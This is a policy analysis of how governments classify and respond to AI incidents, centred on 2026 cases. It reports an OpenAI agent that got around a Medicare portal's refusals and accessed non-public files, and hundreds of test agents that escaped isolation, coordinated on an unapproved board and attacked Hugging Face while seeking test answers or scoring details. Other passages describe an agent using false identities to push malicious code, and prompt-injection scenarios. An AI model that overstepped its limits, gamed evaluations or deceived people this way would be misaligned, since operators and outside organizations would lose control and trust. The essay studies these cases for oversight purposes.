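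Yet even though the paper is about unexpected behaviour, it explains that behaviour using attacks and errors that security staff already understood. In its example of an agent going wrong, a company's planning agent reads an external report containing hidden instructions and ships goods that nobody ordered. The developer insists that the model is normal, the provider blames an "unexpected command", and the investigation stalls. The example illustrates the problem of evidence well, but the agent has followed an adversary's instruction. The next scenario concerns wrongly labelled training data.

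The cybersecurity and intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand released joint guidance on AI agents at the end of April 2026. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) lists the guidance's five groups of risk: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Because behaviour has its own group, an operator can consider what an agent might do even if its permissions and settings are correct. That group could also cover an agent that an attacker has manipulated. The agencies advised organizations to introduce agents gradually, monitor them closely and keep people in charge.

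China's classification is the hardest to determine. According to The Strategist, its national emergency plan of February 2025 listed "AI security" alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and separate national guidelines set out severity levels and a four-phase response to AI incidents. The article calls China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. But it does not define "AI security", and the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the term could cover an attack on an AI system, criminal use of one, or a system that escapes control. Chinese officials knew of the last possibility, because a governance framework issued in September 2024 by the national committee for cybersecurity standards mentioned AI becoming uncontrollable in the future. That does not establish, however, that the emergency plan was meant to cover it.

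The table compares the passages in which each document classifies AI danger. A dash means the passage does not include that category, although the document may discuss the subject elsewhere.

| Document | Adversary's tool | Target | Accidental failure | Uninstructed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register, August 2023 | Disinformation | – | – | – |
| DHS threat assessment, September 2023 | Cyberattacks, influence campaigns | – | – | – |
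| US executive order, October 2023 (definition of powerful models) | Weapons, "powerful offensive cyber operations" | – | – | "Evasion of human control or oversight" |
| DHS guidelines, April 2024 | "Attacks using AI" | "Attacks targeting AI systems" | "Failures in AI design and implementation" | Only as a design failure |
| CISA playbook, January 2025 | – | Danger to "the AI system" | – | – |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 (incident response) | – | – | "If systems fail" | – |
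| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | – | – | Loss of control |
| California SB 53, September 2025 (incidents) | Catastrophic misuse | Theft or alteration of weights that causes death or injury | – | Loss of control, deceiving the developer |
| Japan AI Safety Institute, January 2026 | – | Hidden instructions (example) | Mislabelled data (example) | Behaviour that deviates "in unexpected ways" |
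| Gabbard, March 2026 | Cyber operations, weapons design | – | – | Machines that "autonomously violate" American interests |
| Five-country guidance, April 2026 | – | – | "Design and configuration risks" | "Behavior risks" |
| Nelson, May 2026 | "Deceiver", "force-multiplier" | "Victim or target" | – | – |
| Raunak and Cihon, May 2026 | "Malicious use or Misuse" | "AI Under Attack" | "Malfunction" | "Reward hacking", listed under malfunction |

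Uninstructed action appears most clearly in rules for companies that build AI systems and in advice for organizations that adopt agents. It is missing or hard to find in most of the American material for incident responders. Japan's paper is the main exception. Different people write the two kinds of document, and a responder has little reason to read a European code for developers. Governments had a name for the danger by 2023, but most had not passed it on to the people who would be first to respond to an incident.

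### The institutes change their names

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The announcement of the new name emphasized chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all harms that people cause with AI. The institute also created a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

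British research on autonomous behaviour did not decline after the categories in the announcements changed, which suggests that the categories did not determine the work. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself without help. It divided the task into obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on another computer and keeping the copy running. Researchers found no credible threat yet, though models could already manage many of the steps. In July the institute announced the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. The institute's trends report in December showed that success on self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025.

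In the replication tests, researchers told the models to attempt the steps, so the results show what the models could do, not whether they would do it unasked. Still, an organization interested only in misuse would have had little reason to build these tests.

There is less American evidence, but it supports the same conclusion. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public for advice on securing AI agents, including agents that take harmful actions without any attacker, for example through specification gaming. Cihon, who put reward hacking on the NIST slides four months later, worked at CAISI. It is hard to say how much of this research the centre did, or would have done under its old name. In November 2025 CNAS was still recommending that the government fund CAISI sufficiently and make it the lead agency on AI risks.

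Politics explains the renamings better than routine does. US Vice President JD Vance warned at a Paris summit in February 2025 that too much restriction would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", and "safety" had become associated with restriction. Staff could continue much of their work by describing it as security. Still, an official outside the institutes who reads that a security institute studies weapons and cybercrime might not think to call it about an AI agent that has ignored its limits.

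### Detection, escalation and response

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues assessed how prepared the American government was for three hypothetical AI emergencies. In one, a company loses control of an AI system that is speeding up its own development. In another, a foreign power steals a powerful model. In the last, people use a publicly released model to make biological weapons. For each, they asked whether officials would detect the danger, warn someone senior and have a suitable response.

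Wasil and colleagues found weaknesses at every stage of reporting and response. The 2023 executive order required developers to share the results of safety tests, but a company that noticed a dangerous ability in some other way, halfway through development, had no duty to report it. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might dismiss the warning because they didn't see why an AI system that does AI research is a security problem. The government had no plan ready, because its National Preparedness Report did not include AI. They recommended regular interviews with AI companies' staff, a hotline with trained operators, an AI emergency office and drills.

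The researchers invented the emergencies, so their study shows gaps in the written arrangements but not how officials would behave in a real case. In the loss-of-control scenario, for example, national security officials concentrate on misuse and on competition with China. The researchers wrote that detail into the story, so it is not evidence about actual officials.

AI's absence from the preparedness report is firmer evidence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which produces that report, also runs a national risk assessment, in which it first asks which "realistic threats and hazards" would be hardest to manage. The agency could have included AI without changing the form. Someone only had to consider the threat realistic. NORAD's planners had rejected the scenario of an airliner crashing into the Pentagon because they considered it unrealistic.

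A year later, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of losing control of AI was increasingly plausible and "unaddressed". Governments had no common framework for analysing it and did not agree on the warning signs. Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests, although a model may behave differently when tested. Nobody had set a clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

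Somani and colleagues considered firewalls, malware detection and similar defences essential but possibly insufficient, particularly if an AI system had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They therefore recommended adding to cybersecurity practice rather than replacing it. The AI Action Plan, published a week before their report, included an instruction to extend existing doctrine. This addressed only part of their concern, because a response team can add AI to its manual and still not know when to declare an emergency.

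### Secrecy, priorities and the missing category

Most of this evidence is public, but security agencies keep many of their plans secret. In the foreword to its 2026 assessment, the US Intelligence Community offers policy-makers further information "in a classified setting". A detailed plan for uninstructed action by AI might have existed in that classified material or elsewhere. But a secret plan would have been of limited use to infrastructure operators, AI companies and local emergency services, who would have needed to know their part in it.

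An omission from a public document may also have been deliberate. The same assessment focuses on the most serious threats "primarily during the next year" and warns against treating every problem as equally important. In March 2026 an analyst could reasonably have ranked missiles and ransomware above a danger that had so far appeared mainly in tests. Gabbard's testimony fits this explanation, because she named autonomous machines and then spent most of her time on other subjects. The infrastructure assessments fit it less well, because the agencies had not measured the risks they listed.

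Political interest cannot fully explain the pattern. Under Biden, DHS organized its guidance around attacks and design failures, and under Trump, NIST staff also began with attacks and malfunctions. The two administrations disagreed about AI regulation and had no obvious common interest in leaving out cases where AI acts without instructions. Politics did affect some of the wording, since the Biden administration wrote the clause on evading human control and the Trump administration revoked it.

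At least after October 2023, officials had the idea that people could lose control of AI, but they lacked cases. The category of malfunction may have seemed adequate while the examples were chatbots that invented facts. American agencies did not define a "control incident" for agents that override their operator's limits until October 2026. For the period before that, how officials handled actual incidents is better evidence of what they understood than their published lists.

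## An OpenAI agent in the Australian Medicare statistics portal, 2026

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website that publishes figures on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance. OpenAI was testing the agent with a research question about public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. Nobody had told it to break into anything. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the refusals and read files that were not public. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

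The agent did little damage. It saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names and left a small test file on the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Officials still had to decide what kind of event it was. In November, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of officials' emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct who knew what and when.

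### What the guidance had prepared agencies for

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency responsible for cyber security, had written about advanced AI several times that year. It published its first guidance on 9 April, two days after the AI company Anthropic announced a model with strong hacking skills. On 30 April, ASD (2026) issued an update on what such models could and could not do. At about the same time, it joined four allied countries in issuing the guidance on AI agents that listed "behaviour" as a separate group of risks.

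In May a government advisory warned agencies of a "vulnerability storm", in which AI would find software weaknesses faster than staff could fix them. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* observes that the advisory treated AI as something that speeds up existing cyber problems rather than as a wholly new kind of risk. The advisory mostly recommended familiar measures, such as installing updates promptly and replacing or isolating old systems. Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026) reports that ASD co-signed another warning about AI-powered cyberattacks on 23 June. The agent had entered the portal five days earlier, and nobody in the Australian government yet knew about it.

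The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) addressed the problem more directly in July. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records a 13 July update from ASD on harnesses, the software built around a model that lets it act as an agent. On 24 July, ASD (2026) discussed the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month. It described AI systems that could "autonomously reason about objectives" and find other routes when one was blocked, which fairly describes what had already happened at the Medicare portal. It added that OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test, so the attack did not reflect normal conditions of use.

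That was accurate, but it offered little protection to outsiders. The Medicare agent was also an internal system without the usual safeguards, and an intrusion is no safer for a website's owner because it happens during a test. Judging by the title of GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the July guidance was mainly for organizations considering using agents themselves. Services Australia, which runs the portal, had not adopted this agent and could not adjust its settings. About seven weeks before OpenAI's email arrived, ASD therefore already had the idea that an agent could act without being instructed to, but had presented it to a different audience.

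### The email and the fourteen days after it

OpenAI found the incident in August, during a review of its models' past behaviour begun after the Hugging Face attack. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. The table uses Australian time, which puts the break-in on 19 June.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
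| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Cyber security staff find the email | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff start checking the claim and tell the agency's technology executives | 87 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, and the agency alerts ASD | 88 |
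| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The government announces the incident | 97 |

Ministers and newspapers usually say that OpenAI took 84 days to report the break-in. That figure is the count from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. The gap is 83 days if both dates are given in the same country's time.

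OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a mailbox that the public uses to report security flaws. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that the message began by notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". It recommended that the portal's team investigate, offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and ended with "Best". Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, later said that staff checked the mailbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes.

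The email followed a well-established procedure. Security researchers who find a weakness in a website usually write to the owner privately, so that the owner can repair it before criminals find it. The procedure is meant for helpful outsiders, but OpenAI used it to report a break-in by its own agent. Although OpenAI said in the email that a model had found and used the weakness, its first request was for the reader to fix the website.

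Services Australia's staff did roughly what the procedure calls for. On Friday afternoon they found the email in a "daily sweep" and began to sort it. On Monday they tested whether the weakness was real while strengthening the system, and the agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, gave other executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". Analysts worked on it overnight. On Tuesday, with help from specialists who test systems by trying to break into them, staff confirmed the weakness and the agency told ASD. Checking before raising an alarm made sense because the mailbox attracted hoaxes. The weekend delay is harder to explain, because the agency's cyber operations centre works around the clock.

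The best evidence that officials were thinking about a server flaw rather than an agent is how long they took to contact OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian, Services Australia first asked the company for details on 22 September, eleven days after reading the email. Staff could test their own server without OpenAI's help, but only OpenAI could tell them whether the agent was still running, where the files had gone and what other government sites it had visited.

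ASD had known since the 15th, but the news did not reach the prime minister's office until nine days after the email. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the government's response to major cyber incidents, also heard after nine days, as did the Australian AI Safety Institute, the obvious place to ask about an agent's behaviour.

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email. According to Bot Mutiny, Marles said that Altman had not mentioned the break-in. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six examples that did not include the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware explains that the framework puts incidents affecting other organizations on a "Slow Track" to give those organizations time to repair their systems.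 When the framework was published, the Australian government knew of the incident but had not announced it, and the tabled messages show that its staff worried about OpenAI going public first.

### Hack, infiltration or misaligned activity

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the incident from New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly. He focused on the agent's behaviour, saying that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent and that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". His office later described "a rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

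Marles was more worried by what the agent had done than by the data it had seen. He called the impact "relatively minor", but told ABC Radio that the agent had asked for information, had not received it, and "effectively hacked into that medical portal" to get it anyway. Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It's that unauthorized access which we are very concerned about." But "unauthorized access" is also the usual term for a human hacker's offence, so a listener would not have learned from his words that this was a new kind of problem.

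Cyprus Mail followed its report with a list of earlier Australian data breaches, from the phone company Optus in 2022 to the energy supplier Origin in August 2026. Those breaches all exposed customers' personal information, often that of millions of people. The Medicare case belongs on a list of computer intrusions, but it would rank near the bottom if the list were ordered by harm.

The most careful official wording is in the *Terms of Reference* for the government's review, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet issued on 24 September. It describes a model "undertaking mis-aligned activity during an internet research task, resulting in a cyber incident". "Misaligned" is AI developers' term for behaviour that departs from what people intended. This wording gives both the cause and the result, which neither "hack" nor "vulnerability" does. The review's title mentions only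 an "AI-driven cyber incident", which would apply equally well to a criminal using AI to steal passwords.

### The review and the proposed rules

The department led the review together with five other bodies, whose usual work shows which kinds of expertise the government thought it needed.

| Body | What it normally handles |
|---|---|
| Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Coordinating policy across the government |
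| National Cyber Security Coordinator | Leading the response to major cyber incidents |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Cyber defence and foreign signals intelligence |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Assessing risks from AI systems |
| Office of AI | AI policy |
| Services Australia | Medicare and welfare payments, and the portal itself |

The cyber bodies had far more experience of incidents than the AI Safety Institute, which the government still described in April 2026 as being established. In 2022, when criminals stole the records of about 9.7 million customers of the health insurer Medibank, ASD and the Australian Federal Police sent staff into the company to find out what was missing and close any gaps, according to The Mandarin's *O'Neil invokes new cyber powers as Medibank hack explodes*. After a breach at the electronic prescription service MediSecure exposed the information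 of 12.9 million people, the coordinator's office led the formal evaluation in the Department of Home Affairs' *MediSecure Evaluation Report*.

These earlier responses concentrated on the victim because the attackers were unlikely to answer questions. With an AI agent, the developer is known and may have a record of everything the agent did. The review's instructions allowed for this difference by covering what AI companies should have to tell the government and how they should cooperate during an incident. They also covered whether existing offences and penalties were adequate.

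On 10 November Albanese published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. The government did not publish the findings, so outsiders cannot see what the reviewers thought of Services Australia's handling of the email. The third recommendation is that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would include "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Because the two are listed separately, the reporting could cover an agent that misbehaves without breaking into anything, which would not clearly have belonged in the mailbox for security flaws.

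The recommendation is only to "consider" such a rule. It created no duty to report and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* reports that the government is also considering six obligations for AI companies, including keeping safety controls in place throughout a model's development and allowing independent tests. Albanese promised a new AI safety regulator and said that national standards, due by the end of 2026, would set out a proper way to notify the government. As of December, the government was expected to introduce legislation in 2027.

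This was a clear change from April, when the Australian Government (2026) told a Senate committee that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. The European Union already required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI sent its email 29 days after recording the Medicare incident. The European rule might not have covered an incident that did so little harm, but it does specify which office a company should notify.

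How Australian law applies to the break-in remains unsettled. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry into AI that they had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but the police answer does not establish that. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, but it is difficult to apply when no person chose to intrude. To address this, one recommendation is to consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm. A company could be guilty if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was loaded.

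### How much the old procedure explains

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and for 83 of those days the company had either not found the incident or not reported it. OpenAI attributed the last part of its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, and later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Altman conceded that its protocols "were not up to scratch". Even if Services Australia had passed on the email immediately, the government would still have learned of the incident nearly three months late.

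The government might have been able to learn of the break-in earlier without OpenAI's help. The portal had refused the agent several times beforehand, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected it. If those refusals were logged and nobody was monitoring the logs, that would be a weakness in ordinary monitoring that would have helped a human intruder just as much.

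OpenAI's delay does not explain what happened after 10 September. OpenAI chose the mailbox, and with it the label "vulnerability", but it also stated plainly in the email that one of its models had entered the server. Services Australia's staff could have treated that as the main news. Precedent therefore affected the case twice, first when OpenAI reported its own agent's conduct as a security flaw, and then when Services Australia's staff handled the report as one.

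The government may have responded slowly at first because the data were not very sensitive. The portal held figures on groups of people, and OpenAI's email said that its review had found no evidence of access to personal information. An officer with many reports to check could sensibly have put this one behind a leak of patient records, though the timeline in Information Age does not mention anyone making that comparison. Sensitivity also cannot explain why the response later grew, since the data were no more sensitive on 24 September than on the 11th. By the 24th, the prime minister had complained to Altman in person and set up a taskforce. The response grew when senior people learned that an AI agent had broken in without being asked to.

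Politics probably influenced that response too. Albanese presented the incident as "a clear illustration" of why Australia needed the AI standards his government was already preparing, and stressing OpenAI's 84 days drew attention away from the government's own 14 days. Politics may help explain words such as "rogue" and "infiltrated", but it doesn't explain "potential vulnerability" well, because a security officer used that phrase in writing to colleagues before any minister was involved.

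The strongest argument against blaming routine is that a break-in to a government website is a cybersecurity matter. Somebody had to find the weakness, close it and check for other damage, and ASD and the agency's security staff knew how to do this. The May advisory had told agencies to replace or isolate old systems, and the portal was one. Information Age reported that Gallagher asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected government site. Following the usual advice sooner might have prevented the incident, whether a person or an AI agent was trying to get in.

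The cyber label was correct but incomplete. Officials dealing with a vulnerability naturally ask whether the affected server is now safe, but an agent may have visited many servers, so they also need to ask what else it did. On 24 September Marles said that OpenAI's models appeared to have had "entirely normal" dealings with three other sites, belonging to a national health institute and to agencies in Victoria and New South Wales. The later timeline in Information Age shows that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the health institute before it turned to Medicare. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had retrieved configuration information from a Victorian health reporting system, and that a model researching wildfires had worked out details of a New South Wales parks database that the parks service had not meant to reveal. OpenAI was still investigating and might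 not have been able to tell officials all of this if they had called earlier, but the call would have given them a reason to check those systems before Marles spoke.

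## The Hugging Face attack and the American definition of a control incident, 2026

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because an earlier attack had made it review its models' activity. In July 2026, several hundred of its agents had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The break-in became public within days, so American officials had to interpret it quickly. Three months later, three US agencies published a definition of such events.

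### Who attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safety restrictions deliberately relaxed. According to the news site MeriTalk's summary of OpenAI's 21 July post, the models got out of a closed test environment and into part of Hugging Face's production systems, looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped them before they compromised customer data.

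METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI had first said they were looking for answers.

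On either account, nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked them to solve hacking problems, which involved breaking into computers, but not Hugging Face's. OpenAI's researchers attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it, according to an MIT Technology Review article cited in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. By that explanation, OpenAI had unintentionally helped to produce the behaviour. An official could reasonably have seen the incident as a cyberattack, a badly run test or a product defect.

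### Patching, future attackers and a kill switch

Pete Waterman directs FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's post, he told a FedRAMP conference in Washington that "our world kind of unequivocally changed". He concluded that companies must repair known weaknesses in internet-facing systems much faster. FedRAMP already expected them to do this, and some had objected that they lacked the resources. Waterman said those companies should not be selling software to anyone.

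So the event he considered a turning point had confirmed a policy he already favoured. But the speech is weak evidence of what he thought the main problem was, because he was talking to cloud companies about FedRAMP and would have had little reason to discuss how OpenAI runs its tests.

Edacheril Mathew, the chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told an intelligence conference in Tampa that incidents at three AI companies had strengthened his view that AI agents, rather than people, may carry out large cyberattacks in future, the trade news site ExecutiveGov reports. He also argued that any agency running agents on one of the intelligence agencies' shared networks must set clear limits on them, because about 600 organizations connect to it and one system's actions could affect all the others. Roger Greenwell of the Defense Information Systems Agency returned to the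 need for faster patching.

Two members of Congress focused on the developer instead. On the day of Waterman's speech, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. Lieu also wanted the federal government to have clear authority to shut down "rogue AI models". In September Senator Edward Markey proposed a five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI.

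These reactions resemble the experiment in which sales executives found a sales problem and manufacturing executives found a problem of internal organization. People who run or approve computer systems mostly talked about defending them, and legislators proposed laws. Each group was right about part of the problem. Hugging Face had weaknesses to repair, and OpenAI needed a way to stop its agents. But even if every company in Waterman's audience had patched its systems that week, OpenAI could still have had hundreds of agents trying to break into them.

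### The October definition

On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) issued ten voluntary practices for AI developers. The document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

The title follows a recent executive order. ExecutiveGov explains that agencies must now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Outside the government, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. The agencies' definition of an SI agent requires only a generative model and software that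 lets it use tools and act towards a goal, so many coding assistants would qualify. A company that read the title in the usual sense might wrongly conclude that the guidance was about a problem in the distant future.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" by four conditions:

- One or more AI agents took the actions.
- The actions were significant.
- The actions were uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor an "adversarial source" directed the agent to take them.
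- The actions compromised a policy, control or security measure that the operator had set, explicitly or implicitly, to limit the task or to ensure human oversight.

A control incident can occur without harm to an outsider. For example, an agent can cause one by getting around its limits while staying on the developer's own computers. A "near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

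This threshold differs from those that depend on harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests in July by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorized actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The article uses the case to show why near misses matter. Under the American definition, the case looks like a full incident because the agent had already left its task when it contacted the maintainer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it, so it would probably classify this case as a hazard.

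CISA's January 2025 playbook had treated the AI system as the thing to protect, and in May 2026 Nelson had put "victim or target" first among its roles. The agencies reversed this in October, when they wrote that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as in July, when OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident.

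An agent that broke its developer's security rules could already have caused a cybersecurity incident, so the contrast between source and target is less sharp than it sounds. The new definition adds the cause and also covers limits unrelated to computer security. The agencies mention agents that move machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorization. They also list exploiting a misconfigured system, but human hackers routinely do that, and it is hardly an example from outside cybersecurity.

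The agencies exclude two kinds of action that an operator could easily mistake for uninstructed ones. In a prompt injection, someone hides hostile instructions in material the agent will read. In a backdoored model, someone has secretly planted behaviour that a particular trigger will set off. The agencies regard the resulting actions as instructed, which is reasonable because both cases involve an adversary to find and a route to close, ordinary work for a cybersecurity team. When an agent acts uninstructed, investigators have to look at its training, task and limits.

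The word "significant" is harder to apply. The agencies left a common severity score for future work and asked each organization to set its own criteria, so counts from different organizations may not be comparable. Lebanon24 reports that one AI laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500, while the British institute found unauthorized actions in about one run in 12. The British tests allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, which could explain much of the difference. Without a shared threshold, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from what each organization chose to count.

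### Three invented events

A factory asks an agent to compare prices for a replacement pump. The agent finds that the cheapest supplier is nearly out of stock and orders 40 pumps on the company's account for $200,000. Nobody told it to buy anything, and a request to compare prices implies that it should not. This is a control incident, although nobody has broken into a computer. If a spending limit had stopped the order, the incident would probably be a near-miss.

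A travel company uses an AI agent to sort its email. One message contains an instruction, in invisible text, to send the customer list to an outside address, and the agent sends it. Under the definition, this is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because the agent followed an adversary's instruction. The company's manager might still say that the agent had escaped its limits.

A water company leaves an AI agent to tidy its technical documents overnight. In the morning, staff see that it has copied a file of passwords to an outside storage site. One of the 300 web pages the agent read may have contained a hidden instruction, but some of those pages have since changed. The agent may also have made a backup nobody asked for. Or it may have been following an engineer's vague request to "keep a copy of anything important", in which case its operator arguably instructed it.

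| Event | Who directed the action | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump order | Nobody | Yes | Probably not |
| Customer list | An adversary, through hidden text | No | Yes |
| Password file | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

The water company can see immediately that its passwords have leaked, but it may need weeks to learn why, and whether the leak meets the definition of a control incident depends on the cause. An article sponsored by BeyondTrust, an identity security company, raised this objection to the definition's exclusion of prompt injection. According to Lebanon24's summary, the article argues that an agent's intention is usually unknown when an incident happens, while investigators do have an account, its permissions and a record of actions. BeyondTrust has a commercial reason to start with accounts and permissions, but it is right that this evidence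 is usually available before the intention is known.

The missing label need not delay the first response, because the water company should stop the agent and change the passwords whatever the cause. The next steps depend on the cause. If a web page contained a hidden instruction, other agents may have read it too. If the agent acted without instructions, the company should stop similar agents and call the developer. A careful responder would act on both possibilities until the evidence ruled one out.

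Reporting is a bigger problem, because a company that waits to establish the cause of a control incident may report it too late for the information to be useful. Some cases may never be clear. If the hidden text asked only for a list of file names, and the agent also deleted a log that was in its way, then an adversary directed the listing, but nobody directed the deletion. The definition would be easier to use if responders could report a suspected control incident on the first morning and confirm or withdraw the label later.

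### From the cyber handbook

The agencies built their guidance on Special Publication 800-61, NIST's handbook for cybersecurity incidents. The latest edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), organizes the work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The October document combines the first three into "prepare", keeps the others and adds "report". Many of its practices carry a code from NIST's cybersecurity framework, so a security team can match them to checklists it already uses.

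All seven of the handbook's examples of an incident involve an attacker, such as one who deploys ransomware or uses phishing emails to commit fraud. Nelson and colleagues note that organizations have no direct control over their adversaries' methods. An AI developer, by contrast, trained the agent, can examine it and can usually stop it.

That control brings a problem the handbook did not have to address. A hacked server learns nothing from being repaired, but if an incident happens while a developer is training a model, the developer may accidentally reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to behave in ways that are harder to detect. The October practices recommend that developers design recovery to avoid both outcomes, according to the lawyers' summary in the National Law Review. This is one of the clearest signs that the practices do more than replace the word "attacker" with "agent".

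The reporting arrangements are closer to the old procedure. A developer should first notify the organizations affected, including any whose systems the agent used to reach other systems. It must file any reports the law requires, including cybersecurity reports to CISA. After that, it may voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about control incidents and near-misses. The agencies want these voluntary reports to explain the agent's unsanctioned actions, not just list the systems it compromised. Finally, the developer should tell the public, where appropriate, as early as it can.

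Companies therefore do not have to explain why an agent acted, and any explanation they give goes to different offices from the compulsory report. A company that did only what the law required might tell CISA about a break-in without telling the specialists in agent behaviour. The factory with 40 unwanted pumps would probably not have to make a cybersecurity report, so the government might never hear about the case.

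Even so, these arrangements would have improved the handling of the Medicare case. OpenAI would have had guidance to share timelines and transcripts with Services Australia's responders. The agencies also ask developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which might have let an Australian official contact OpenAI sooner than eleven days after reading its email.

### The organizations that agents reach

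The strongest criticism of the document is that it is mainly for a few companies, even though their agents can reach almost anyone with an internet connection. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that the guidance is particularly for "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards" and other high-risk systems that are not public.

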